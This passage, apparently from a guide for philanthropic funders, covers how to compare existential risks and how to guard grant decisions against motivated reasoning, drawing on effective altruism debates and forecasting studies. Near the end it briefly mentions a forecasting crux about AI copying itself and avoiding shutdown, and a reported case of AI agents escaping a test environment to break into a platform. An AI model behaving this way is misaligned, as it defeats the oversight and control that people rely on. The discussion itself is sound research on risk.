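A drawback of separate budgets is that, on the second view, each $1 million spent on nets instead of the request loses nearly 100,000 expected lives. Setting the shares also takes judgement, since being 20% confident in an ethical theory doesn't oblige a funder to spend 20% of the money according to it. But like a cap on long shots, separate budgets stop a funder from spending all the money on the strength of one argument.

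Rigidly separate budgets can miss projects that serve the goals of both. Protective equipment, for example, might save lives in an ordinary pandemic and reduce the chance that an engineered one kills everyone. If the equipment costs $10 million and the managers of each budget value it at $6 million, neither would buy it alone, but they should buy it together because its combined value is $12 million.

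Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) says that the organisation directed over $1 billion in 2025. According to its later post on expanding its AI safety and biosecurity work, about $416 million went to those areas, which would be roughly two-fifths of the total. In 2026 Coefficient Giving has also been giving much more to global health and farm animal welfare. It now directs money for a growing number of outside donors, so it can let them decide part of how the money is divided between causes.

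### Putting every cause on one scale

Other researchers try to compare all causes directly. *Cause Prioritization & Global Catastrophic Risk* (Clatterbuck, 2024) presents a model that the research organisation Rethink Priorities built for this. Users choose assumptions, such as how much risk a project removes or how long its effects last, and see how the ranking of causes changes.

One of the studies behind the talk, by Laura Duffy, counted only the next 120 to 180 years. It measured projects by how many basis points (hundredths of a percentage point) of risk they removed per $1 billion. Researchers who work on existential risk typically expect an effective project to remove between 0.1 and 10. Duffy found that extinction-risk projects removing less than about 1.5 were roughly comparable with malaria nets. Those removing much more were 10 to 50 times as good, and about 100 times as good on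 the most favourable assumptions. The reduction claimed in the invented request is one basis point per $1 billion if its 1% refers to extinction, and 0.1 if it refers to a catastrophe with a one-in-ten chance of killing everyone.

Campaigns to free hens from cages did at least as well as extinction work in every scenario that Duffy considered plausible. This result depends on Rethink Priorities' estimates of how much hens can suffer compared with people. Clatterbuck acknowledges that some people will find those estimates too high, but says that even with lower estimates, extinction work was much better than the hen campaigns in only a couple of scenarios.

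The model also forces users to consider that a project might do nothing or make things worse. In one scenario, a project has a 20% chance of having any effect and, if it has one, a 55% chance that the effect is good. If a bad effect would be half as large as a good one, the expected reduction in risk is

0.2 × (0.55 − 0.45 × 0.5) = 0.065

of what the project achieves when it succeeds. If the invented applicant's "one part in 10,000" describes success, the cost rises from $6,600 to about $101,000 per expected life. A funder should ask whether the applicant has already allowed for failure.

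Attitudes to risk also change the ranking, and Clatterbuck distinguishes three kinds of caution. People who most want to avoid the worst outcomes may favour extinction work even more than people who maximise expected value do, as long as the work is unlikely to backfire. People who want to be sure of making a difference, or who dislike betting on unknown probabilities, lean towards global health. Within biosecurity, Clatterbuck tentatively suggests that protective equipment and air filtration look good under all three kinds of caution, since they are useful in ordinary outbreaks and hard to misuse. Searching for dangerous viruses in the wild is meant to prevent pandemics, but it looks bad because the findings could help someone start one.

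The model has no single correct setting. When another Rethink Priorities researcher, Arvo Muñoz Morán, compared assumptions about the long-run future, one combination made that future 110 million times as valuable as another. A model with that range can't determine how a funder should split a budget, but it can show which assumption a proposed split depends on. Often two colleagues have been disagreeing about that assumption without noticing.

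### Letting several evaluators decide

The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which mainly supports work on existential risk from AI, has several evaluators each estimate how valuable successive amounts of money would be to each applicant. An algorithm uses these estimates to recommend grants, and the funders make the final decision. The evaluators therefore estimate marginal returns directly, and can record that an organisation would make excellent use of its first $500,000 but poor use of the next $500,000.

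The method also lets one enthusiastic evaluator get a project funded when others dislike it. Averaging everyone's scores would favour projects that nobody objects to, and an unusual idea might never get funded. But the optimiser's curse applies to evaluators as well as to projects. If their estimates are typically wrong by a factor of three, the highest of twelve independent estimates will typically be about six times too high.

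The fund's main round in 2026 had twelve evaluators in three groups, called the Main, Freedom and Fairness tracks. Manifund reports that the fund expected to recommend $14–28 million in total and ended up recommending about $63 million. The Freedom track, which the fund expected to account for $2–4 million, came to $31 million and was the largest of the three. Gaps this large make the fund's support hard for applicants to predict, but they aren't necessarily a fault, since there would be little point in consulting evaluators who could only confirm a plan.

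According to Manifund, the chief executive of the company that runs the process said the round had caused confusion, delays and a backlash from some evaluators, and that some applications evaluators had recommended did not go forward. The company has since consulted a panel of nine outside participants on grants whose overall effect is disputed, but the panel's opinions aren't binding.

The fund, rather than the evaluators in the main round, decided how much should go to other causes. It arranged separate rounds for climate change, animal welfare, and human self-enhancement and empowerment, and set aside $2–4 million for each before anyone had compared their applications with those about AI.

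## How motivated reasoning distorts the choice among existential risks

An applicant who asks for $10 million supplies most of the numbers the funder will use to judge the request, and usually wants it approved. The funder's staff may want that too, especially if they recommended the hazard as a priority. Motivated reasoning here rarely involves lying, because people look harder for evidence on one side, stop checking when they reach a welcome answer, and end up believing the result.

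*The motivated reasoning critique of effective altruism* (Zhang, 2021) quotes a consultant who wrote a cost-effectiveness study of a medical device in the 1990s for the company developing it. The company never pressed for a particular answer, but it paid well and provided dinners and travel. The consultant thought the work was objective, but reread it about ten years later and found that almost every choice and estimate slightly favoured the device. Each was reasonable by itself, so the peer reviewers had noticed nothing.

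Small biases like these multiply. Suppose the invented request really costs $6,600 per expected life saved, and the applicant is 20% too generous about each of five inputs: the chance of a catastrophe, the average death toll, the chance that the project works, how much it would reduce the risk if it did, and the share of the work that nobody else would have done. The request then looks 1.2⁵ ≈ 2.5 times as good as it is, at about $2,650 per life. It now seems cheaper than GiveWell's top charities, even though no single input looks unreasonable.

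### Bias, error, selection and exaggeration

Honest mistakes are as likely to make an estimate too pessimistic as too optimistic. If the applicant were wrong by 20% about each of the five inputs, in random directions, the errors would partly cancel and the total would typically be off by a factor of about 1.5. A funder can't tell honest error from motivated reasoning by looking at one estimate. The difference appears only over many estimates, when the errors are repeatedly in the same direction.

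A selection effect doesn't require anyone to make a mistake. A friend of Zhang's who traded cryptocurrency pointed out that nearly all new companies in the field made sense only if the price of bitcoin was going to rise at least fivefold. People who doubted that had little reason to start one. A survey of founders would therefore reach optimists, even if every founder had reasoned carefully.

Researchers and activists have used dramatic climate forecasts as a call to action for decades. *The risks of communicating extreme climate forecasts* (2021) describes an argument by David Rode and Paul Fischbeck of Carnegie Mellon University that this can backfire. People can only ever see an apocalyptic forecast fail, because nobody would be around to see it come true. A dramatic forecast is not proof of deliberate exaggeration, which requires knowing that the claim is too strong, and many of the forecasters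 presumably believed what they said. Some of the advocates Bliss interviewed came closer to deliberate exaggeration, since they hid from officials the uncertainty they expressed among themselves.

### Who studies a risk and who pays for it

People who find a hazard alarming are more likely to spend a career on it. Suppose 1,000 equally able people each estimate the chance that a hazard will cause extinction. Their median estimate is 1%, and individual estimates typically differ from it by a factor of three. If the 100 people with the highest estimates go to work on the hazard, the median estimate in the new field will be about 6%, even though nobody has reasoned badly or yet learned anything by joining.

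In the 2022 forecasting tournament, the median estimate of extinction risk by 2100 happened to be 6% among the experts and 1% among the superforecasters. Selection could account for that whole gap, but so could the experts' knowledge, and the tournament can't separate the two. (The same doubt applies to the 59 leaders in the field who gave their estimates at a summit in February 2026.)

Once people have joined a field, their jobs depend on others believing that the hazard is large. A researcher who concludes that it is a tenth as likely as everyone thought gives funders a reason to cut the budget that pays the researcher's salary. Zhang observes that organisations in effective altruism often evaluate their own work and hardly ever conclude that it wasn't worth the money. Ajeya Cotra, an analyst at Open Philanthropy, checked one such evaluation by contacting people whose career changes 80,000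 Hours had counted among its main successes. When Cotra asked more detailed questions, some of them gave 80,000 Hours a much smaller role than it had claimed.

Money can also shape a field without changing anyone's mind. Zhang compares this to a country where all political donations are anonymous and money helps candidates win. Politicians who already agreed with the donors would come to dominate, even though none had changed position to please them. In the same way, a funder that supports the researchers it finds most convincing will build a field that mostly agrees with it. Coefficient Giving supplied 72% of the money that Manifund counted for AI safety in 2025. Zhang left it, then called Open Philanthropy, off a list of organisations that outsiders ought to evaluate, because so many organisations and researchers depended on its grants that Zhang thought an independent evaluation unrealistic.

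### Borrowed opinions

In a small field, people sensibly take account of what their colleagues think. But they may treat each colleague's opinion as fresh evidence when all of the opinions come from the same few sources. If n people make errors that correlate with one another at ρ, their average is only as accurate as the average of

n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent opinions. For 16 people whose errors correlate at 0.5, this comes to about 1.9. Adding more people of the same kind never raises it above 2.

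The way a group judges newcomers can make this worse. One commenter on Zhang's post imagined dismissing a newcomer as naive for not being confused enough about the important questions, and then noticing that everyone who isn't naive is confused. Likewise, a group that dismissed newcomers as naive for not worrying enough would find that all sensible people are worried.

### A cause that wins on every count

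Gregory Lewis, an effective altruist, describes a man, Oliver, who believes that donating to the opera is the best way to promote the arts. When Eleanor says she cares more about human welfare, Oliver replies that the opera is best for that too. Lewis calls this suspicious convergence. Things that do well by one standard often do fairly well by another, but the best by one is seldom the best by the other. For example, the tennis players with the fastest serves are not the best players. If the top cause by one standard had a one in four chance of also being top by each of three others, independently, its chance of being top by all four would be 1 in 64.

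In two of Lewis's five examples, people become convinced that the far future matters most, then decide that the animal or poverty charities they already supported are the best way to improve it. They argue that nobody knows how to help the far future directly, which may be true, but it is just as hard to know how a poverty charity affects the far future, and they seldom ask whether another charity would affect it more. Lewis could think of no good examples among people who work on the far future itself, and attributed this to either personal bias or the small number of such people.

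The claim that reducing extinction risk is the best use of money both for future generations and for people alive today is an obvious candidate for motivated reasoning. Shulman and Thornley don't make that claim, and their package costs far more per present-day life saved than bed nets do. A project that is best by one standard and merely good by another is not suspicious. Lewis adds that it is less surprising for one option to be best by both standards when there are few options, when the standards are closely related, or when a few options are far better than the rest.

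Research can also seem urgent because people want to do it. In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2021) noticed that scholars of existential risk were often willing to stop dangerous biological research but tended to recommend more research on making AI safe. They suspected that the scholars' desires explained the difference, because advanced AI is central to the future many of them hope for and experiments on dangerous viruses are not. The observation is now dated, since the open letters of 2023 and 2025 called for restraint on AI as well.

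A commenter on Zhang's post saw a similar problem. The commenter thought people justified whatever they already wanted to work on by arguing that even a small chance of improving the far future makes a project worthwhile. Another commenter found this puzzling, because someone who cares only about the far future still has to find the project that improves it most. That is a good reply to the argument, but people can still use the argument as an excuse.

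### The case against effective altruism

Zhang, a researcher at Rethink Priorities who writes under the name Linch, expects motivated reasoning to flourish when people have ideological reasons to want a particular answer, get little feedback, and have little contact with respected outsiders who disagree. Effective altruism meets all three conditions. Work on extinction gets extremely little feedback, because no one will ever observe that a particular grant prevented it. Zhang admits that the list leaves out the movement's strengths, such as its habit of open argument.

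If motivated reasoning is common, outside checks should find errors that mostly flatter the organisation, and more careful analysis should usually lower the estimated benefit. Zhang gives several examples that fit:

- Giving What We Can, which asks people to pledge part of their income to charity, discounted future donations by only 3.5% a year in a 2015 estimate of its impact. Similar organisations were then using something like 10% to 20%. It also assumed that 5% of members would drop out each year, which proved optimistic.
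- A 2018 critique of Animal Charity Evaluators found errors that mostly made animal charities look better.
- ALLFED, which plans how to feed people after a global catastrophe, published an estimate of its own cost-effectiveness. An outside reviewer arrived at a noticeably lower figure, though still a large one. The reviewer thought that ALLFED was unusual for its openness, and no worse than others.

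Only the ALLFED example concerns global catastrophes. Zhang claims only that the evidence is what one would expect if motivated reasoning were common, and agreed in the comments that the examples might be a biased selection and that the theoretical part of the post was stronger.

The optimiser's curse would also produce the same pattern without any motive. The estimates that attract attention tend to be the highest ones, so re-examining them will usually lower them even if the errors were honest. A fair test would re-examine a random sample of analyses, including those of unfunded projects. The average estimate would fall if the errors were motivated but stay about the same if they were honest. Zhang suggested studying a complete or representative sample but did not do so.

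Some readers offered counterexamples. The Center for Applied Rationality dropped much of what it had taught when it began in 2012 after concluding that the teaching had little effect. An Open Philanthropy employee reported that whenever they investigated a project to influence AI, they found it nearly as likely to do harm as good. A year later, Zhang criticised the post for treating the movement as a single body, although a small number of people make most of its important decisions, and for addressing only what people did and overlooking what they failed to do. Zhang also knew of no decision that the post had improved.

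Giving up explicit numbers doesn't remove the bias. In *The value of cost-effectiveness analysis*, Thorstad asks why many effective altruists became less keen on such analysis, and says that without better arguments critics may suspect a sociological explanation. One person who had changed their mind replied that they had simply reassessed the arguments, but agreed that the whole thing "smells like motivated reasoning". Another effective altruist, debating Zhang, defended the change on the grounds that nobody can run a trial on arms races. This person offered to bet at 100 to 1 that Zhang could not, in 1,000 hours, build a good quantitative model of even one person's choice of job. They may well be right, but a funder has fewer steps to check when an applicant relies on judgement instead of a model.

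### Cremer and Kemp on methods and money

Cremer and Kemp argue that the dominant approach to studying existential risk rests on three uncommon beliefs: that people should use technology to become something better than human, that more happy lives always make the world better, and that effects on the distant future should often decide what we do today. Under Bostrom's definition, a billion years of fair and sustainable life without major technological progress would count as an existential catastrophe. Someone who doesn't share these values could agree with the field about all the facts and still reject its list of risks.

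Some critics object to setting priorities by asking whether each hazard could kill everyone. Decades of data limit what anyone can plausibly say about climate change, but nobody has built the AI that might cause extinction, so it is harder to rule out a story in which it does. Priorities chosen this way, they argue, will partly reflect researchers' preferences and imagination. *Beyond Simple Existential Risk* similarly criticises treating hazards as nearly independent causes. Doing so makes it seem sensible to ask which hazard is the biggest, even though a real disaster might involve several at once.

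Motivated reasoning can distort judgments about risk most where data are scarcest, so funders have reason to be wary of claims with little evidence behind them. But new technologies always lack data, and some of them are dangerous. For example, a funder who considered only well-documented hazards would have dismissed nuclear weapons in 1940.

Cremer and Kemp report that by December 2021 Open Philanthropy had given $196 million for work on risks from AI, $99 million for biosecurity and $37 million for global catastrophic risks, although not all of the AI money concerned existential risk. Elon Musk and the cryptocurrency billionaire Vitalik Buterin had paid for other work, and the main research centres were in Oxford, Cambridge and the San Francisco Bay Area. These facts show that the field depends on a few donors, but they are weaker evidence that the donors determined its conclusions. Bostrom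 published the field's central ideas in 2002 and 2003, before Open Philanthropy existed, so its funding cannot have created them, though it may explain why they grew more than competing ideas.

Cremer announced *Democratising Risk* in a forum post that described how difficult it had been to publish. More than 20 people had reviewed the paper, about half of them chosen because they were likely to disagree. According to Cremer, some reviewers, often senior scholars, tried to stop its publication, largely because they feared it would offend funders. Cremer did not know whether the fear was justified.

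Several people connected with funding denied that funders punish dissent. MacAskill offered to help pay for detailed criticism. Someone from Open Philanthropy wrote that whoever had given the warning did not speak for the organisation, and the head of EA Funds, another grantmaker, said it was interested in funding critiques. These replies are reassuring about the funders' intentions, but scholars will censor themselves if they merely believe that dissent is punished. A record of which critics applied for grants and which received them would be better evidence.

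Other readers thought the paper was weak. One said it covered too much, often asserted claims without arguing for them, and ignored how hard it is to represent future generations in a democracy. The same reader thought it a terrible sign if researchers lose funding for criticising the dominant view, but quite proper if they lose it because their criticisms are poor. But funders who hold the dominant view will tend to find criticisms of it poor.

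A different defence is that unusual values do no harm in a field that most of the world ignores. If longtermists pay for research on extinction while others pay for schools and hospitals, each group is specialising. This defence works well for private money, but less well when the field advises governments, as it increasingly does. In *Democratising Risk*, a later version of the paper, Cremer and Kemp (2024) call the approach undemocratic partly because it suits elites who help to create the risks.

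Kemp also has a favoured subject. *Climate Endgame*, which Kemp led, appeared the year after the paper and called for more research on the worst climate outcomes.

### From extinction to concentration of power

In May 2026 Hutchinson, a longtermist herself, examined in unusual detail whether longtermists had good reasons to shift their attention from extinction towards the danger that a small group could use AI to take extreme power. She set out two kinds of explanation. Some were changes in the world that would justify the move, while others might have caused it without justifying it:

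| Changes that would justify the move | Pressures that might have caused it anyway |
|---|---|
| AI systems understand what people want better than many expected, so an AI with wholly alien goals seems less likely | Turmoil on OpenAI's board made the pursuit of power by AI companies vivid, even to people who had already expected it |
| AI is advancing fast enough to outpace governments, but slowly enough for a few people to plan how to control it | American politics has become more divided, so protecting democracy feels more urgent |
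| The US government has opposed safety legislation and shown less respect for the separation of powers | Many newer allies care little about the far future and find concentrated power more believable than extinction |

Hutchinson found the reasons for prioritising concentration of power solid enough to shift some priority towards it, but she wasn't sure it was now comparable to extinction, because extinction is permanent and the effects of most attempts to influence the distant future fade. She was inclined to give dangers other than extinction somewhat more weight than before, but worried that she was partly following a general mood without fully understanding the reasoning behind it.

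A reader suggested in the comments that longtermists had realised how far an ordinary good future might fall short of the best one. Hutchinson replied that this argument had been around since the late 2010s. People who heard it back then had no new reason to change their minds. An old argument can explain a recent shift only if more people have come across it or something else has made it more convincing.

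Readers suggested other explanations. One thought the whole change might come from emphasising whatever the public found easiest to accept. Another suggested that the people who care most about extinction had stopped calling themselves longtermists, which would make the remaining longtermists look less concerned about it even if nobody had changed their mind. A third pointed out that many longtermists are philosophers with no special expertise in technical AI safety. If that explanation is right, they have moved towards questions they are better equipped to answer, which could be a sensible use of their skills or a bias towards seeing their own subject as important.

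MacAskill defended the move on its merits. He estimated a less than 1% chance of an event by 2100 that would stop Earth's life from ever spreading to the stars, and a more than 50% chance of one that would meaningfully change the long-term value of civilisation. The second figure would be lower if it covered only events whose effects people could predict. He also guessed that effective altruists and AI safety funders still put 10 to 100 times as much money and labour into AI safety as into preventing extreme concentration of power, so he saw the move partly as a correction.

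He supplied some evidence that priorities had shifted, from a survey at the February 2026 summit. Respondents imagined assigning a highly capable person who could work productively on anything, and ranked nine areas:

| Rank | Area |
|---|---|
| 1 | People using AI to concentrate power |
| 2 | Misaligned AI that seeks power |
| 3 (tie) | AI's effect on knowledge, coordination and decision-making |
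| 3 (tie) | Governance after AI reaches human level |
| 5 | Biological risks |
| 6 | The character of AI systems |
| 7 | The wellbeing and rights of AI systems |
| 8 | Acausal trade (cooperation between agents that can't communicate) |
| 9 | Governance of space |

Only 16 people answered, and MacAskill warned that they were probably not typical even of the summit. The survey was also done only once, so it can't show what the same people would have said five years earlier. A ranking doesn't show how far apart the areas are, so first and second place could be almost level. If the respondents had influenced one another as much as in the calculation above, their answers would be only about as informative as two independent opinions. Acausal trade came second to last, which is mildly reassuring because people who ranked causes by intellectual appeal might have put it higher.

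### Pressures to play a risk down

Outside the field, incentives often discourage warnings instead. *Crying wolf* (Caviola, Coleman and colleagues, 2024) reports ten studies with 5,342 participants and finds that people are reluctant to warn about unlikely disasters. A disaster with a 5% chance of happening probably won't happen, and people who warn of one expect others to call them alarmist and blame them for the cost.

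In one study, 397 Americans imagined being experts who saw a 5% chance of a new virus emerging within three years and killing millions. They could recommend a $10 billion vaccine, and the money would be wasted if the virus never appeared. On a scale from 1 to 7, their willingness to warn averaged 4.56 if the public would know their names and 5.25 if they could stay anonymous.

Another study compared a storm that had a 1% chance of killing 100 million people with one that had a 99% chance of killing a million. Although the expected deaths are almost equal, participants were more willing to give up a quarter of a month's income to warn anonymously when the disaster was unlikely (3.67 against 3.24). In a separate study, 500 AI researchers also worried more about criticism for raising an unlikely but severe risk from AI than for raising a likely but smaller one. Their fear has some basis, since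 even judges and lawyers thought a warning less justified when the disaster had not happened.

These were imagined situations, and the differences were modest. The average participant in the virus study still leaned towards warning publicly. The result applies best to an expert who speaks alone. Caviola and colleagues found that people are much more willing to warn once others have, and several well-known AI researchers now have. Someone at an organisation that works on extinction risk may face the opposite pressure, since their colleagues would be more surprised to hear that the risk is small.

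AI companies have an interest in playing down dangers that might lead to regulation. According to *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), a paper on how to win public support for action on AI risk, the technology lobby and the Trump administration's attitude meant that policies that speed up AI were likely unless the public mobilised. Critics also accuse companies of talking about extinction to distract from present harms, so the same interest might lead a company to exaggerate. Many people who fear AI are also technology enthusiasts who would love to be wrong.

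Selection also affects sceptics. *Motivation gaps*, written by someone who doubts that AI is an existential risk, concedes that much criticism of effective altruism is hostile or lazy and would never persuade a believer. Someone who decides that a danger is negligible usually works on something else, while someone who thinks it could kill everyone may spend years improving the case. A funder who compares the two sides' documents will therefore find more detailed work on the alarmed side, whether or not the danger is real.

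### How large the bias is

Nobody has measured motivated reasoning among people who work on extinction risk, so the size of its effect in this field is unknown. Seth Herd, who studied the brain basis of cognitive biases for a US intelligence research programme before turning to AI safety, argues in *Motivated reasoning, confirmation bias, and AI risk theory* that experiments tend to understate the problem, because bias enters at several stages of a long argument and compounds. That is plausible, and the five slanted inputs in the invented request compound in the same way.

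A funder can still ask how large the bias would have to be to change a decision. The invented request is estimated to cost $1,250 per expected life saved, and it would stop being cheaper than GiveWell's top charities if that estimate were between 2.8 and 4.4 times too favourable. Ordinary wishful thinking could produce an error that large. If future generations count and risk later falls to 0.1% per century, the cost is $1 per life, and the estimate would have to be thousands of times too favourable. But the $1 figure depends on beliefs about future centuries, where there is the least evidence to correct a hopeful or fearful person.

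Bias also matters less for choosing among extinction risks if it affects them all equally. If everyone in the field overstates every hazard fivefold, the ranking stays the same. The tournament gives a hint that something like this may happen:

| Chance of extinction by 2100 | Median expert | Median superforecaster |
|---|---|---|
| From AI | 3% | 0.38% |
| From nuclear war | 0.55% | 0.074% |
| AI's figure divided by nuclear war's | 5.5 | 5.1 |

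The experts' figures are seven or eight times as high as the superforecasters', but the two groups agree closely on how the hazards compare. Whatever causes the gap seems to affect the overall level of the estimates much more than the ranking. Both groups could still share a bias about AI. The table also doesn't show what an extra dollar would achieve against either hazard.

### What a motive proves

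Lewis points out that Oliver could be biased and still be right about the opera, so it would be a fallacy to reject his argument because of its source. But Lewis also thinks it would be unwise to ignore the source. A Christian apologist who presents evidence for God has probably chosen it with care, so a listener who finds the case persuasive should allow for what the apologist left out.

How far a funder should discount a claim for motivated reasoning depends on how likely the speaker would have been to make it if it were false. Suppose a funder thinks there is a 1% chance that a hazard is serious. If a specialist says it is serious, but would say so 95% of the time if it were and 90% of the time if it were not, the funder's estimate should rise only to about 1.05%. If the same claim came instead from an outsider who would make it 80% of the time if the hazard were serious and 10% of the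 time if it were not, the estimate should rise from 1% to about 7.5%.

This calculation applies when a funder relies on a specialist's word. If the specialist also gives an argument, the funder can check its steps, and whether they are sound doesn't depend on who wrote them. Hutchinson may be right that the general mood influenced her, but whether a small group could use AI to take power permanently depends on how quickly AI improves, who controls it and what governments do in the meantime.

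## Guarding a funding decision against motivated reasoning

A funder can rarely tell how much an applicant's hopes, or those of its own staff, have affected an estimate, but it can arrange the decision so that those hopes have less influence. Some checks work only if the funder sets them up before seeing any answers.

### How much checking is worth

Taken at face value, the invented request would save 8,000 lives in expectation. Suppose the funder suspects wishful thinking and considers true figures of 8,000 and 800 equally likely, which gives an average of 4,400. Bed nets at $4,500 per life would save about 2,200 people for the same $10 million, so a funder who checked nothing further would approve the grant.

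With a perfect check, the funder would switch to nets whenever the true figure was 800. That would happen half the time and save about 1,400 more lives when it did, or 711 on average. Saving 711 lives with nets would cost $3.2 million, so a $100,000 review pays for itself if it catches one bad request in 32.

But a review can also reject a good request, which means about 5,800 fewer lives saved in expectation. A review that catches 40% of bad requests and wrongly rejects 10% of good ones does slightly more harm than good, even before counting its fee. The checks therefore have to distinguish good requests from bad ones, not just make the funder harder to persuade.

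### Stating beforehand what would lower the estimate

Before commissioning any research, the funder can ask the applicant, and any of its own staff who favour the grant, to write down what findings would lower their estimates and by how much. This is the easiest check, taking an afternoon, and it catches people who would treat any result as support.

The answers also have to fit together, because today's estimate should equal the average of the possible later ones, weighted by their probabilities. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues (2024), in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, give the example of someone who puts the risk of an AI catastrophe at 25% and picks a question with a 20% chance of a reassuring answer. That answer would lower the estimate to 6.2%, and the opposite answer would raise it to 29.7%:

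0.2 × 6.2% + 0.8 × 29.7% = 25%

An applicant makes a mistake by saying that bad news would raise their estimate of the risk from 1% to 2% but good news would leave it at 1%. If both claims were true, the estimate should already be above 1%.

In the study by Rosenberg and colleagues, at least half the people on each side of the AI debate could identify a question that was 5–10% as informative as being told whether AI would cause a catastrophe. So people can name questions whose answers would shift their views, though perhaps not far. The study did not test whether doing this improves grant decisions. For a grant, commitments about the project are usually more useful than commitments about the hazard, because the funder will learn within a year or two whether the equipment works.

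### Asking people with no stake in the answer

The next step is to get estimates from people whose income and standing don't depend on the hazard being serious. This helps correct for the way a field attracts people who already find its hazard alarming. Ten forecasters working 20 hours each at $100 an hour would cost $20,000, or 0.2% of the hypothetical $10 million grant.

The evidence that outsiders are more accurate is weak, since superforecasters and experts have scored about equally well so far in the 2022 tournament. Outsiders' main advantage is that their mistakes are likely to have different causes from experts' mistakes. Outsiders can also have stakes, because a forecaster known for sober judgement may not want to be seen predicting the end of the world.

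### Putting believers and sceptics together

If insiders and outsiders disagree, a funder can ask them to work on the disagreement together in an adversarial collaboration. Rosenberg and colleagues made a thorough attempt at this for AI risk in a Forecasting Research Institute study. In April and May 2023, they brought together 11 experts concerned about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters.

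Over eight weeks, the participants read background material, made forecasts, and argued online and in video calls. They also looked for cruxes, which are questions whose answers, usually expected by 2030, would change their minds. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. "Existential catastrophe" meant extinction, or a collapse that kept the population below 1 million or world output below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years.

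| Median forecast | Concerned | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100 (start of study) | 25% | 0.10% |
| The same (end of study) | 20% | 0.12% |
| By 2100, AI outperforms humans at thinking in over 95% of economically relevant fields | 88% | 90% |
| Within 1,000 years, AI causes extinction, halves the population or makes people's wellbeing very low | 40% | 30% |
| Year in which AI displaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2045 | 2450 |

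The two sides hardly converged, even though each could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain the gap. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said the reason was the attention that policymakers and the public had begun to pay to AI risk after the release of GPT-4, so arguments made during the project don't explain all of the movement.

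One of the best cruxes was whether METR, a group that tests AI systems, or a similar organisation would find that AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down. Rosenberg and colleagues expected the answer to narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5. The two sides mostly wanted different evidence. The concerned participants' best questions were about research on giving AI the right goals, while the sceptics' were about lethal technologies and demonstrations of AI seeking power in harmful ways.

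Much of the disagreement came from different starting assumptions, which eight weeks of debate could not settle. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, and distrusted long theoretical arguments. The concerned participants started from the fact that many large mammals died out when humans arrived. Both sides said they would learn a lot from seeing whether their peers changed their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues think this is mainly because a peer's change of mind would signal surprising new information, but relying on peers in this way also means that 11 people on one side are not 11 independent sources.

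The study had a small sample and recruited its concerned experts through effective altruism and the staff of Open Philanthropy, which paid for the study, so we can learn little from it about AI experts in general. The journal *Risk Analysis* later published a version as *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (2025). TNW reports that in July 2026 OpenAI's agents got out of a test environment and broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. It would be worth asking the same people again, because the sceptics had said that real demonstrations of dangerous behaviour would shift their views.

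The study mainly helps a funder see whether the disagreement matters to the decision. One participant thought a 1% chance of most of humanity dying called for the same policy response as a 25% chance. That may be right for a government, but a grantmaker with a cost limit can't ignore the difference. If the invented request concerned this hazard, and every such catastrophe killed everyone, each expected life saved would cost about $63 at the concerned group's estimate of 20% and about $10,400 at the sceptics' estimate of 0.12%.

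The funder should also decide in advance how to combine conflicting estimates. The ordinary average of 20% and 0.12% is about 10%. The geometric mean, which multiplies the two numbers and takes the square root, is about 1.5%. Either result would support the grant here, but in a closer case, someone who had already seen the estimates could pick the method that gave the decision they wanted.

Adversarial collaboration works better when an experiment can test the disagreement. *An adversarial collaboration on the rigidity-of-the-right* (2025), a political psychology paper by Shauna Bowes and colleagues, tested three rival hypotheses about ideology and people's willingness to update their beliefs. The researchers preregistered their tests and ran them on 6,181 Americans. Nobody can test extinction this way, but a believer and a sceptic could agree on a trial of the applicant's equipment and on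 what result would count as failure.

*Why They Disagree*, a working paper on how guests on the Lex Fridman podcast argue about AI risk, sorts their premises into definitional, factual, causal and moral ones. A funder can use the same categories to decide how to handle a disagreement. More research may settle a factual dispute, but if two advisers differ on whether future generations count, further estimates of the risk won't resolve the disagreement.

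### Paying people to attack the case

A red team is a group the funder pays to find flaws in a proposal. It is best at catching errors that anyone can verify once somebody has noticed them, such as mistaking a five-year budget for one year's spending, or the mismatched units in Jones's model. The outside reviews of Animal Charity Evaluators and ALLFED show that reviewers can find errors, but they don't show how often a red team would change a grant decision for the better.

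Reviewers who earn a bonus for lowering an estimate will lower it, so a better contract pays them for finding any error that changes the result by more than, say, 20% in either direction. People assigned to attack a proposal may write a stronger case than they believe, so the funder should also ask each of them privately for an honest estimate.

Checks also take time. Coefficient Giving approved one $10 million grant in 12 days, and a two-week red team would have more than doubled that time. One compromise is to release $1 million immediately and the rest after the review, provided that the funder is really willing to withhold the rest if the review goes badly.

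### Scoring old grants

A funder that records applicants' and grantmakers' predictions can later see who was too hopeful. Recording a few probabilities with each grant takes little work, but the check is slow and needs many predictions. Suppose a grantmaker gives each milestone an 80% chance, and only 60% of them happen. Even if the 80% estimates were right, a result that bad or worse would occur by luck 26% of the time with five independent milestones, but only about 3% of the time with 20.

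Someone other than the grantee should decide whether each prediction came true, because organisations can overrate their own role in a success, as Ajeya Cotra's check on 80,000 Hours suggested. Even a perfect record would show only that a team hires on time and builds what it promises, not that its work made extinction less likely.

### Using several evaluators

If each evaluator has a 40% chance of noticing a fatal flaw, there is a 78% chance that at least one of three working independently will notice it. If all three would miss the same flaws, the chance stays at 40%. Evaluators should therefore write down their estimates before they talk, and the funder should choose people who tend to disagree.

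Lightcone Commons, a new platform that advises several donors at once, had confirmed 15 part-time evaluators by November 2026 and expected to grant about $45 million in its first round. According to Manifund, evaluators share a fee of 2% on top of the grants, which would come to about $900,000 at the full rate, or an average of $60,000 each. The fee gives them no reason to prefer one project to another, but it slightly rewards them for recommending more spending, which a flat fee would avoid.

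The Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2026 round doesn't show that its twelve evaluators chose better grants than a single programme officer would have chosen.

### Disclosing and removing financial interests

Coefficient Giving tells its staff to refuse gifts from grantees where they politely can, and to disclose any worth more than $50. Staff also need approval before accepting outside payments. These rules are easy to apply and deal with the most obvious conflicts, but they cannot address the largest one, which is a specialist's interest in the field continuing to exist.

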